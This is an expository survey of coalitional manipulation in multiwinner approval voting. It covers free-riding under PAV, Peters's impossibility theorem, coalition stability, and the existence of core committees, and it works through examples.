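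Approval voting with k seats is strategyproof if voters seek cardinality or superset gains and a fixed order breaks ties. Peters explains that a voter can change her sincere ballot only by adding candidates she does not approve, which raises their scores, or by leaving out candidates she approves, which lowers their scores. Neither change can increase the number of winners she approves.

The jury example shows that approval voting is not group strategyproof. Every juror approves two of the six pieces, so approval voting and Bloc give the same result. When everyone votes sincerely, o1 and o2 win, and no senior approves either winner. When the seniors all vote for b1 and m1, those two pieces win, and each senior sincerely approves one of them. This is a cardinality gain for all four seniors, and also a superset gain, because none of them had an approved winner to lose.

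A Beethoven enthusiast gains because the Mozart enthusiasts approve b1 in return for her approval of m1, which does not itself benefit her. With a single seat, no such exchange can work. For every member to gain, each would have to sincerely approve the new winner and not the old one. But their sincere ballots would then already give the new winner a point from each member and the old winner none, so no other ballots could help the new winner more against the old one. With several seats, members can gain from different winners, and each can support a candidate who benefits only other members.

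The exchange works only if members' preferences differ. If they all approve the same candidates, their sincere ballots already give those candidates as many points as possible and the other candidates as few as possible, so the members have nothing to trade.

Under approval voting, the outsiders also lose at least as many approved winners in total as the coalition's members gain. This is because sincere ballots elect a committee with the most approvals in total, so any other committee has at most the same total. The four seniors gain one approved piece each, and the three juniors lose two each. The whole electorate therefore can never gain together, and a coalition whose members all gain has at most k members for every outsider.

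Caragiannis and colleagues define a stronger form of group strategyproofness, which also rules out plans that benefit one member and leave the others no worse off. Approval voting fails it even with one seat. Suppose w and x tie, w comes first in the tie-breaking order, one coalition member approves both and another approves only x. If the first member drops w, x wins, so the second member gains and the first is no worse off. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule satisfies the stronger form when the number of seats is at most m − 2. "Reasonable" here means only that if all the voters approve exactly the same k candidates, those candidates win.

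### Deciding on each candidate separately

Coalition members can exchange support even when candidates do not compete for a fixed number of seats. Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou studied such choices in *Voting by Committees* (1991), for example a club deciding which applicants to admit when it may admit any number. The "committees" in the title are groups of voters, not sets of winners.

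They assumed that each voter's preferences are separable, meaning that adding an applicant she likes always improves the result for her, whoever else gets in. They showed that the strategyproof rules that can produce every possible set of new members are those that decide on each applicant separately. For each applicant, such a rule specifies which groups of voters are large or important enough to admit that person, and a group that can admit someone can still do so when more voters join it. Admitting everyone whom a majority approves is one such rule. Barrot and colleagues call it minisum and note that a single voter cannot manipulate it if she judges results by their Hamming distance from her ballot.

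A coalition can insist that every member gains and still succeed. Suppose five voters decide on applicants a, b and c by majority. Voter 1 wants only a, voter 2 only b, and voter 3 only c, while voters 4 and 5 want all three. Each applicant has three approvals, so all three get in. If voters 1, 2 and 3 hand in blank ballots instead, each applicant has only two approvals and nobody gets in. Each of these three voters loses the one applicant she wanted but avoids the two she did not want, so her Hamming distance falls from 2 to 1. The example relies on a pattern that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976, in which a majority of voters are on the losing side of a majority of the questions.

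Salvador Barberà, Dolors Berga and Bernardo Moreno found restrictions on voters' preferences under which every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof (*Individual versus Group Strategy-Proofness: When Do They Coincide?*, 2010). These restrictions cover candidates on a line, where voters like a candidate less the further she is from their favourite. The median rule shows why a coalition can't gain in this case. If every member would gain from a winner further to the left, then all their favourites lie to the left of the median. Their sincere ballots already pull the result leftwards, so a false ballot can only leave it where it is or push it to the right. Members who all want to move the result in the same direction have nothing to exchange, whereas voters 1, 2 and 3 in the club want different things, which gives them room for a deal.

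### Finding a plan that suits everyone

Yang asks how hard it is for a coalition to find a plan from which all its members gain. The coalition knows the outside ballots, its members' sincere ballots and a committee that wins when everyone is sincere. It looks for new ballots such that every member prefers each committee that could then win to the original one. Because this requirement covers all tied committees, the coalition can act without risk even if it does not know how the organiser will break ties, or if they are broken at random. Yang has in mind a vote in several rounds, where the organisers announce a provisional result and voters may revise their ballots.

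Yang studies three versions of the problem. One requires a cardinality gain for each member, and another requires a superset gain. The third uses stochastic dominance to compare the set of tied committees before the change with the set after it, so it doesn't need to pick one old committee as the baseline.

The cardinality version is close to the egalitarian aim of Bredereck and colleagues. If utilities are 0 or 1 and the coalition measures gains against the result of sincere voting, it needs a committee in which the smallest gain is at least 1. The egalitarian aim makes ℓ-Bloc hard to manipulate, so one would expect hardness here too, and Yang proves it for four rules.

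| Rule | Committee elected | Yang's result for coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | most approvals in total | NP-hard |
| Satisfaction approval voting | most points, when each voter splits one point equally among the candidates she approves | NP-hard |
| Net-satisfaction approval voting | as above, but each voter also splits one negative point equally among the candidates she does not approve | NP-hard |
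| Minimax approval voting | smallest Hamming distance from the ballot that is furthest away | NP-hard |
| Proportional approval voting | highest total when a voter's approved winners count 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | no hardness theorem |
| Chamberlin–Courant | most voters with at least one approved winner | no hardness theorem |

The result for the four hard rules holds in all three versions of the problem. Under proportional approval voting (PAV) and Chamberlin–Courant, even computing the winners is NP-hard, so a coalition may be unable to check whether a plan has worked.

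### Nine voters and three seats

Yang's proof for approval voting translates Vertex Cover into an election. Vertex Cover is the problem of choosing s points of a network so that every link has at least one end among them, and it is NP-hard even when every point has exactly three links. Each point becomes a candidate, and each link becomes a coalition member who approves its two ends. There are s seats, and four outside voters approve s further candidates.

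Two example elections each have three seats, nine coalition members and four outsiders. The members approve only candidates from p1, p2, p3, q1, q2 and q3, and the outsiders approve c1, c2 and c3.

- **Election A.** Each member approves one p and one q, and every such pair has one supporter.
- **Election B.** Three members approve two of the p candidates each, a different pair for each member. Three others do the same with the q candidates. The last three approve p1 and q1, p2 and q2, and p3 and q3.

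In both elections, sincere ballots give each p and each q three points and each c four, so the outsiders' candidates take all the seats and no member has an approved winner. A member therefore gains, in either the cardinality or the superset sense, exactly when at least one candidate they approve of wins.

The coalition can elect any three candidates it likes, because nine approvals beat four. In Election A it should elect p1, p2 and p3, which gives every member exactly one approved winner. In Election B no committee gives every member an approved winner. Satisfying the three members who approve pairs of p candidates takes at least two p winners, and the same is true of the q candidates, so satisfying everyone would take four seats, and there are only three. The committee {p1, p2, q3} leaves out only the member who approves q1 and q2, and the other eight could form a coalition without her.

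A fast general method for deciding whether all the members can gain would therefore also solve Vertex Cover. In this construction, the members outnumber the outsiders and have no trouble electing their candidates. The hard part for the nine members is agreeing on which three candidates to elect. Yang contrasts this with many single-winner rules, under which a majority coalition can always elect a candidate it has agreed on.

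The proof works only if the committee size can grow. Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to s, as the comparison with Clique showed, so this translation does not show that the coalition's problem is hard when there are few seats.

### When the search is easy

A small coalition can find its plan quickly under approval voting. Yang shows that if any plan works, one works in which all members cast the same ballot, containing only candidates whom at least one member approves. The coalition can sort the candidates into types by which members approve them, as it did for ties, and try every combination of how many to support from each type. Within a type, the scores from voters outside the coalition determine which candidates it should support.

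With three members, seven types of candidate matter, one for each non-empty group of members. If there are 30 candidates, the coalition has at most 112,500 combinations to try. Yang's method takes polynomial time for any fixed number of members, but with nine members there could be 511 types.

The task is also easy when there are few candidates. Under approval voting, the coalition can test every possible common ballot, and with ten candidates there are at most 1,024.

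Under satisfaction approval voting, members may have to cast different ballots, as in the earlier example with seven candidates, so Yang's method has to consider how many candidates of each type each member supports. This still takes polynomial time for a fixed number of members, and the same holds for net-satisfaction approval voting. Yang's paper leaves open whether the problem is easy for small coalitions under minimax approval voting, PAV or Chamberlin–Courant.

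### Free-riding

Members with identical approvals gain nothing from coordinating under approval voting, but they can gain under PAV. A voter's first approved winner adds 1 to a committee's total, while her third adds only 1/3. If two of her candidates are going to win anyway, she can leave them off her ballot so that a third candidate who needs her support gets a full point from her. This is free riding, because she relies on other voters to elect the candidates she leaves out. Peters calls it Hylland free riding, after Aanund Hylland, who described it in 1992.

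Suppose ten voters fill three seats. Six approve a, b and c, and four approve a, b and d. PAV elects {a, b, c}. The four also want d elected, and a and b seem safe, so some of them consider approving only d. The table gives the total PAV score of each committee.

| Voters who report only d | {a, b, c} | {a, b, d} | {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **17** | 16.33 | 15 |
| 1 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
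| 2 | 14 | **14.67** | 14 |
| 3 | 12.5 | **13.83** | 13.5 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 | 13 |

One voter manipulating alone can only force a tie, and {a, b, c} still wins if ties go to the alphabetically first committee. Two voters manipulating together keep a and b and also get d, which is both a cardinality and a superset gain. The other two supporters of d gain just as much while voting sincerely.

If all four report only d, three committees tie, and two of them leave out either a or b. In those two, the four have two approved winners, as many as under sincere voting, but they have lost one they approve. Free-riding works only while enough other voters support the candidates that the free-riders leave off their ballots. If the six also reported only c, no ballot would contain a or b. The rule would elect c and d, leaving one seat for a and b, although all ten voters approve both.

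The same trick works under other rules. Aziz and colleagues give an example with two seats under satisfaction approval voting. Voter 1 approves a and b, two voters approve a, c and d, and one approves only a. Candidate a is far ahead, b has half a point, and c and d have two thirds each. If voter 1 leaves out a, then b gets her whole point and takes the second seat. Aziz and colleagues give a similar example for reweighted approval voting, where a voter's ballot loses weight once one of her candidates wins. In both examples voter 1 succeeds alone, as one voter did in the earlier PAV election with five voters, so none of the three rules is strategyproof, let alone group strategyproof.

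Free-riding always means dropping names. Peters notes that under PAV a voter can never gain by adding candidates to her sincere ballot.

### Proportionality against strategyproofness

Approval voting avoids free-riding, but it can leave a large minority without any representative. Peters proved in 2018 that this is not a coincidence. His theorem concerns rules that take approval ballots and always return exactly one committee, and it uses three conditions:

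- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common, as when everyone votes for a party. If at least n/k voters approve c and nobody else, then c wins. (Here n counts all the voters.)
- **Strategyproofness.** No voter can achieve a superset gain by leaving approved candidates off her ballot.
- **Weak efficiency.** If at least k candidates have some approval, nobody without any approval wins.

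No rule satisfies all three conditions if there are at least three seats, at least one more candidate than seats, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of seats. All three conditions are weak. The first protects only groups who vote for a single candidate in an electorate divided into separate parties. The second allows a voter to gain by adding names to the ballot, or by losing one approved winner and getting two others they approve of. The theorem is about single voters, but it also rules out any group strategyproof rule that meets the other two conditions.

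Peters found the core of the proof with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. This core uses three voters, four candidates and three seats, so n/k is one voter. Suppose the ballots are {a, b}, {c} and {d}. Proportionality requires c and d to win, so the last seat goes to a or b. These two are interchangeable, so suppose it goes to a.

Now suppose voter 2 approves a and c instead. If {a, c, d} did not win, she could report only c, which would restore the starting ballots and elect both of her candidates. So {a, c, d} must win. Next, suppose voter 1 approves only b. Proportionality gives seats to b and d, and the third goes to a or c. It can't go to a, because then a voter who really approved a and b could get both by reporting only b. So the committee is {b, c, d}.

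Eleven more steps of this kind lead to the ballots {a, b}, {c} and {a, d}, for which the committee has to be {a, b, c}. If voter 3 then reports only d, the ballots are the same as at the start and the committee is {a, c, d}, so she gains d and keeps a. Therefore no rule for an election of this size meets all the conditions. Peters extends the result to larger elections by showing that a rule that met the conditions there would also yield one for this small election.

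Peters added weak efficiency to the theorem in 2020 while repairing a gap in this extension. The requirement that k divide the number of voters is harder to interpret. For some small elections that do not meet it, the solver found rules that satisfy the conditions, though Peters knew of no short description of them. The requirement is no longer needed if proportionality protects slightly smaller groups, so that a candidate must win whenever more than n/(k + 1) voters approve only that candidate, whatever the other ballots are. The same share of the vote guarantees a seat under SNTV. With this version of proportionality, no rule satisfies the conditions when there are at least three seats and at least k² voters.

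Barrot and colleagues found a similar conflict between strategyproofness and concern for the worst-off voter in elections where the number of winners is not fixed. They study a family of rules that runs from minisum, which gives equal weight to every voter's Hamming distance, to minimax approval voting, which considers only the largest distance. If nine of ten voters want both of two proposals and the tenth wants neither, minimax adopts just one, so a single extreme ballot can greatly influence the outcome. A single voter can manipulate every rule in the family that gives more weight to larger distances, but not minisum. In simulations, the share of elections that a voter could manipulate rose almost in proportion to how close the rule was to minimax.

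### How much a free-rider has to know

Peters's theorem shows that some voters could gain from free-riding, but not that they could recognise the opportunity. A voter who drops a candidate from their ballot and misjudges how others will vote may lose that candidate. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* measures how many other ballots a single voter must know before they can safely drop a candidate with a chance of a superset gain.

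Under PAV, knowing n/k of the other ballots can be enough to make free-riding safe. Suppose there are 1,000 voters and ten seats, and a voter approves c1 and c2. If she knows that 100 others approve only c1, then c1 is certain to win and she can safely drop it. For some combinations of the remaining ballots, giving c2 her full point gets c2 elected too. If she knows at most 89 ballots, dropping a candidate cannot be both safe and profitable, whatever those ballots contain. In general, that limit is n/(k + 1), rounded down, minus one. It cannot be raised for all elections, because in the six-voter, two-seat election described at the beginning, the formula gives one ballot and knowing two is enough to make free-riding safe.

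Both numbers shrink as the number of seats grows, so safe free-riding under PAV becomes easier. A reliable poll of one district or one union branch might provide the necessary information.

The same paper proposes a family of rules that give up some proportionality for more protection. Under d-RPAV, a voter's jth approved winner counts as d/(j + d − 1). With d = 1 this is PAV. As d grows, later winners count almost as much as the first, and the rule approaches approval voting. If at least dn/k voters approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters is guaranteed to have an approved winner. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 voters and ten seats.

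| d | Value of a voter's first three approved winners | Group sure of some representation | Known ballots that never make dropping a candidate both safe and profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAV) | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 100 voters | up to 89 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 200 voters | up to 152 |
| 3 | 1, 3/4, 3/5 | 300 voters | up to 199 |
| 5 | 1, 5/6, 5/7 | 500 voters | up to 262 |

Increasing d enlarges the protected group faster than it strengthens the protection. Raising d from 1 to 5 makes the group five times as large but only about triples the number of ballots a free-rider can know and still be unable to act safely. For any d, the guarantee covers at most half the electorate. The paper conjectures that no reasonable rule other than approval voting can do better, and leaves open whether some other rule offers a better trade-off.

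These limits apply to a voter who acts alone and takes the other ballots as given. Members of a coalition can tell one another how they will vote and arrange the ballots that make free-riding safe. In the PAV election with 1,000 voters, 100 partners could promise to approve only c1, and any other member who approves c1 and c2 could then drop c1 from her ballot. If her partners kept their promise, she would know as much as the theorem requires.

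## Will the members keep to the plan?

Nothing so far obliges the partners to keep such a promise. Most models of coalitional manipulation take the coalition as given and study only what it can achieve. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, consider this the main drawback of such models, except where an outsider such as a briber directs the voters. Bredereck and colleagues acknowledge that their own model leaves out how coalitions form, whether they are stable and how to keep them from splitting. They defend the model partly by arguing that finding the most profitable coalition requires first knowing what each one could achieve. They add that a coalition can be stable only if no member gets less than she would have got under sincere voting, though this condition is not sufficient.

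### Plans that one member can undo

In the earlier SNTV election, the utilitarian plan is for both coalition members to vote for b1, which is worth 10 to member 1 but only 1 to member 2. If member 2 instead joins the outsider who votes for m2, m2 has two votes and b1 has one. Then o1 and m2 win, as under sincere voting, and member 2 gets 7. Member 1 cannot stop her, because one vote is not enough to elect b1. The egalitarian plan, in which both vote for m1, fails in the same way, because member 2 gets 5 if she keeps to it and 7 if she doesn't.

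The seniors' plan for the jury is more stable. Suppose each senior cares only about how many of the winners she approves. If all four vote for b1 and m1, each gets one winner she approves. A Beethoven enthusiast who instead votes for b1 and b2 still gets only one, because b2 has no other supporters. The two Beethoven enthusiasts can't elect b2 together either, since their two points are fewer than the juniors' three. Any larger group of defectors would include admirers of both composers, and two seats can't give all of them a second approved winner.

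A senior neither gains nor loses by defecting. A Beethoven enthusiast who approves b1 and b2 still gets b1, but m1 is then tied with the modern pieces. This is worse for the Mozart enthusiasts, so the pact depends on some goodwill.

A senior with more detailed preferences may have a reason to defect even if the plan meets Bredereck and colleagues' condition. Suppose a Beethoven enthusiast values b1 at 10, o1 at 6, and o2 and m1 at 0. The sincere result is worth 6 to her and the agreed one 10. But if she approves b1 and o1 while the others keep to the plan, both win with four points each, ahead of m1 with three, and the result is worth 16 to her.

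### Paying a member to stay

In the SNTV election, a payment of 6 to 10 from member 1 would make up for member 2's loss. But if member 1 pays before the vote, member 2 can take the money and vote for m2. If she is to pay afterwards, she may refuse. Even with secret ballots, member 1 can protect herself by promising to pay only if b1 wins, since b1 can win only if both members vote for it. Member 2 still has to trust her to keep the promise. In a large electorate, the result would rarely reveal who had defected.

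In *Coalitional Voting Manipulation*, Bachrach, Elkind and Faliszewski study which coalitions will form in single-winner elections when members can pay one another. They define a coalition's value as the most it can add to its members' total utility, compared with sincere voting, while everyone else votes sincerely. The members then divide this gain. A division is stable if no subgroup could have gained more by manipulating on its own, and game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core.

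The same definitions work for committees. In the SNTV example, the total rises from 7 to 11, so the pair's value is 4. Neither member can gain alone, so any split of the 4 is stable. The seniors' pact is stable without payments. Each senior gains 1 from it, so any three of them gain 3 in all. If three broke away and lost ties, the best they could secure would be both pieces by the composer whom only one of them likes, for a total of 2.

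A larger coalition can have a lower value. Suppose the seniors invite a junior, who values o1 and o2 at 1 each. The five members can still get at most 4 in total, but sincere voting would already give them 2, so the value falls from 4 to 2. The seniors would have to compensate the junior for a plan they could carry out without her. Bachrach and colleagues therefore look for the coalition with the highest value. For each candidate, the voters who would gain from that candidate's election pool their gains and pay the cheapest set of other voters whose help they need.

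Working out which candidates might benefit from such a coalition can be hard. Bachrach and colleagues show that deciding whether any coalition would choose to elect a given candidate is NP-complete, even when each voter has one vote and there are only five candidates. A group that could elect her may prefer to elect someone else.

In *An NTU cooperative game theoretic view of manipulating elections*, Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues (2011) study the stability of coalitions whose members cannot pay one another, and define two versions of the core for them.

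### Agreeing on the same ballots

The seniors must also agree on which Beethoven and which Mozart piece to support. Four pairs suit them equally well, so agreeing to "vote for one of each" is not enough. If two seniors approve b1 and m1 while the others approve b2 and m2, each of these pieces gets two points and the modern pieces win, just as if nobody had manipulated. If each senior picked one of the four pairs at random, the chance that all four would pick the same pair is 1 in 64. A convention, such as choosing each composer's first piece on the list, would solve this.

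A convention is harder to agree on when members prefer different versions of the plan. Slinko and White give an example with four voters and one seat, where each voter has one vote and ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, a, c, and the other two put c first. Under sincere voting, c wins. Voter 1 can elect b by voting for b, and voter 2 can elect a by voting for a, so each would prefer that the other switch. If both switch, c still wins.

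### Too many followers, or too few

Slinko and White avoid such conflicts by considering only voters with identical preferences. Each of these voters decides separately whether to cast the same insincere ballot, while all other voters are sincere. They call the ballot safe if a voter who casts it can never end up worse off than under sincere voting, however many of the like-minded voters join her. It is unsafe if it can leave her worse off because too many of them cast it ("overshooting") or too few ("undershooting").

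Their smallest example of overshooting uses the Borda rule, with one seat and the same tie-breaking order. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates a, b, c, voter 3 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 4 ranks them c, b, a. Sincere ballots give b five points, a four and c three. If voter 1 moves b to the bottom of her ballot, all three candidates tie at four points and a wins. Voter 2 can do the same on her own. But if both do it, their least favorite candidate, c, wins with five points.

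Undershooting can do as much harm. In another of Slinko and White's Borda elections, 41 voters choose among five candidates and C wins under sincere voting. Some voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D, E and consider submitting B, A, D, C, E instead. B wins if at least eight of them do so, but if only two to six do, they lower C's score without raising B's enough, and E, their last choice, wins.

Voters who divide their support under SNTV also risk overshooting. Suppose there are two seats, four outsiders vote for p, and 12 like-minded voters prefer x to y and y to p. If everyone votes sincerely, x and p win. The 12 would like some of them to switch to y.

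| Voters who switch to y | Votes for x | Votes for y | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 12 to 9 | 0 to 3 | x and p |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | x, and either y or p |
| 5 to 7 | 7 to 5 | 5 to 7 | x and y |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | y, and either x or p |
| 9 to 12 | 3 to 0 | 9 to 12 | y and p |

If each of the 12 tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, they elect both candidates 61 per cent of the time. About 7 per cent of the time, so many switch that the coalition loses its favourite and ends up with y and p. Slinko and White mention studies of real multiwinner elections in which too many supporters of leading candidates seem to have deserted them. A list that assigned six voters to each candidate would remove the risk, and nobody on it would have a reason to defect, since all 12 want the same result. Taiwan's parties used birthday rules for this purpose.

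A strategic vote can also be safe and still fail. Slinko and White point to supporters of Ralph Nader in 2000 who preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Voting for Gore could not make the result worse for them, no matter how many of them did it. But too few switched. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, while 97,488 people there voted for Nader.

Fear of miscoordination does not deter all manipulation, however. Slinko and White prove that under every non-dictatorial rule that can elect any of three or more candidates, some voter can sometimes change the result in her favour with a safe ballot. This strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

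### When the other ballots are unknown

Coalition members who trust one another may still not know how outsiders will vote. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, study such coalitions under rules that elect a single winner. The members know one another's preferences and can commit to joint ballots. They can also work out which candidates could win with any given joint ballots, depending on how the outsiders vote.

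A coalition's false ballots are an obvious group manipulation if they improve the worst case or the best case for every member. They improve the worst case if some candidate who could win under sincere ballots is worse, in every member's opinion, than every candidate who could win under the false ones. They improve the best case if some candidate who could win under the false ballots is better, in every member's opinion, than every candidate who could win under sincere ones.

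Small coalitions rarely have such opportunities. Arribillaga and colleagues show that if a rule always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, no coalition smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation. With at least three voters and three candidates, some coalition with a bare majority has one, except when there are exactly four voters and three candidates. In that case, some of these rules, including the Borda rule, have no obvious group manipulation. If a rule uses only each voter's favourite and there are at least three candidates, it is immune to obvious group manipulation only if it has a dictator.

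The theorems do not cover committees, but the test is easy to apply to them, and the four seniors pass it. If all four approve b1 and m1, those pieces win whatever the three juniors do. If the seniors vote sincerely, the juniors can elect o1 and o2. The seniors therefore don't need to know anything about the juniors' ballots.

The two members in the SNTV election pass it as well, if o2 would win a tie against their candidates. When both vote for b1, it is certain of a seat, because three outside votes can't give two rivals two votes each. That guarantees member 1 at least 10 and member 2 at least 1, whereas sincere ballots could elect o1 and o2, which are worth nothing to either member. Both therefore have reason to agree to the plan while the outside votes are unknown. But the coalition can break up if member 2 learns that an outsider has voted for m2, because she would then rather defect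 and get 7.

### Another meaning of stability

So far, a stable coalition has meant one that no member or subgroup wants to leave. Researchers who study fair representation instead call a committee stable if no group of voters has a justified complaint about its share of the seats. The set of these committees is called the core, and its definition for approval ballots does not involve manipulation.

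A group can object to a committee by proposing a set of candidates, possibly smaller than the committee. The group's share of the voters must be at least the proposal's share of the seats, and every member of the group must approve more candidates in the proposal than in the committee. A committee is in the core if no group can object to it. Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, explain the rule with money. Each voter has one dollar, and a seat costs the number of voters divided by the number of seats. A group can object if it can afford a set of candidates that all its members prefer to the committee.

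Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, give an example with six voters and three seats, where each voter has one dollar and a seat costs two. Voter 1 approves c1, c2 and c3, voters 2 and 3 approve c2 and c4, voters 4 and 5 approve c2 and c5, and voter 6 approves c4 and c5. The committee {c1, c3, c5} is not in the core, because voters 2 to 5 together have enough money for c2 and c5, and each of them approves more candidates in that pair than in the committee. The committee {c2, c4, c5} is in the core.

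A core committee can still be open to manipulation. In the jury, a seat costs 3.5 dollars. The four seniors can afford one piece, but there is no piece they all approve, so they have no valid objection to o1 and o2. They can still replace both by coordinating their ballots.

Conversely, a group can have a valid objection without being able to elect anyone. In the earlier Bloc election for five seats, 60 voters who approve the same five candidates win every seat, whatever the other 40 do. If those 40 all approve the same five other candidates, they are a large enough share of the voters to claim two seats, so they have a valid objection.

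### Does the core always contain a committee?

Aziz, Brill and others asked whether every approval election has a core committee, and the question remained open for about a decade. In *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (2025), Peters proved that a core committee always exists when there are at most eight seats, and Goel and colleagues proved the same for at most eight voters. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, then proved that every approval election has a core committee and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

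The proof gives each voter a budget of one dollar. She divides it between payments to winners she approves and a reserve, which must be at least as large as her largest payment. No winner may receive more than the price of a seat, and the supporters of any loser must together hold less than that price in reserve.

If such payments exist for a committee, no group can object to it. Suppose a group proposes a set of candidates that all its members prefer to the committee. Let each member assign to every winner in the proposal what she already pays that winner, and to every loser in it whom she approves her full reserve. She approves more candidates in the proposal than in the committee, and her reserve is at least as large as any of her payments, so she assigns at least a dollar in total. But no candidate in the proposal receives more than the price of a seat, and the losers receive less, so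 the group has too little money to afford its proposal.

In the example with six voters, {c2, c4, c5} meets all the conditions. Voter 1 can pay c2 half a dollar and keep the other half. Each of the others can pay a third of a dollar to each of her two approved winners and keep a third. Then c2 receives about 1.83 dollars, c4 and c5 receive one dollar each, and voter 1, the only supporter of c1 and c3, has half a dollar left.

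These equal shares come from PAV. In larger elections they can make voters pay too much for a popular winner, and PAV can then choose a committee outside the core. Becker and colleagues' rule chooses the committee and the payments together, keeping each voter's shares as even as possible without overcharging anyone. They show that if a loser's supporters had enough left to buy a seat, replacing some winner with that loser would improve the rule's score. A committee with the best score is therefore in the core.

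OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long interactive session with the three researchers, and a proof checker has verified the existence theorem. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* reports that Peters doubted the team would have found the proof without the model, but doubted that the model could have solved the problem from a simple prompt.

The theorem depends on voters comparing committees by the number of winners they approve. *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains*, by Pierczyński and Skowron, shows that the core can be empty with some other kinds of preferences.

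A rule that always elects a core committee does not remove the incentive to manipulate either. Every core committee meets the proportionality condition in Peters's impossibility theorem, and Becker and colleagues' rule also meets the theorem's efficiency condition. Therefore, when ties are broken in a fixed order, the rule sometimes lets a single voter gain by leaving names off her ballot. The elected committee is in the core for the submitted ballots but may not be in the core for voters' true preferences.
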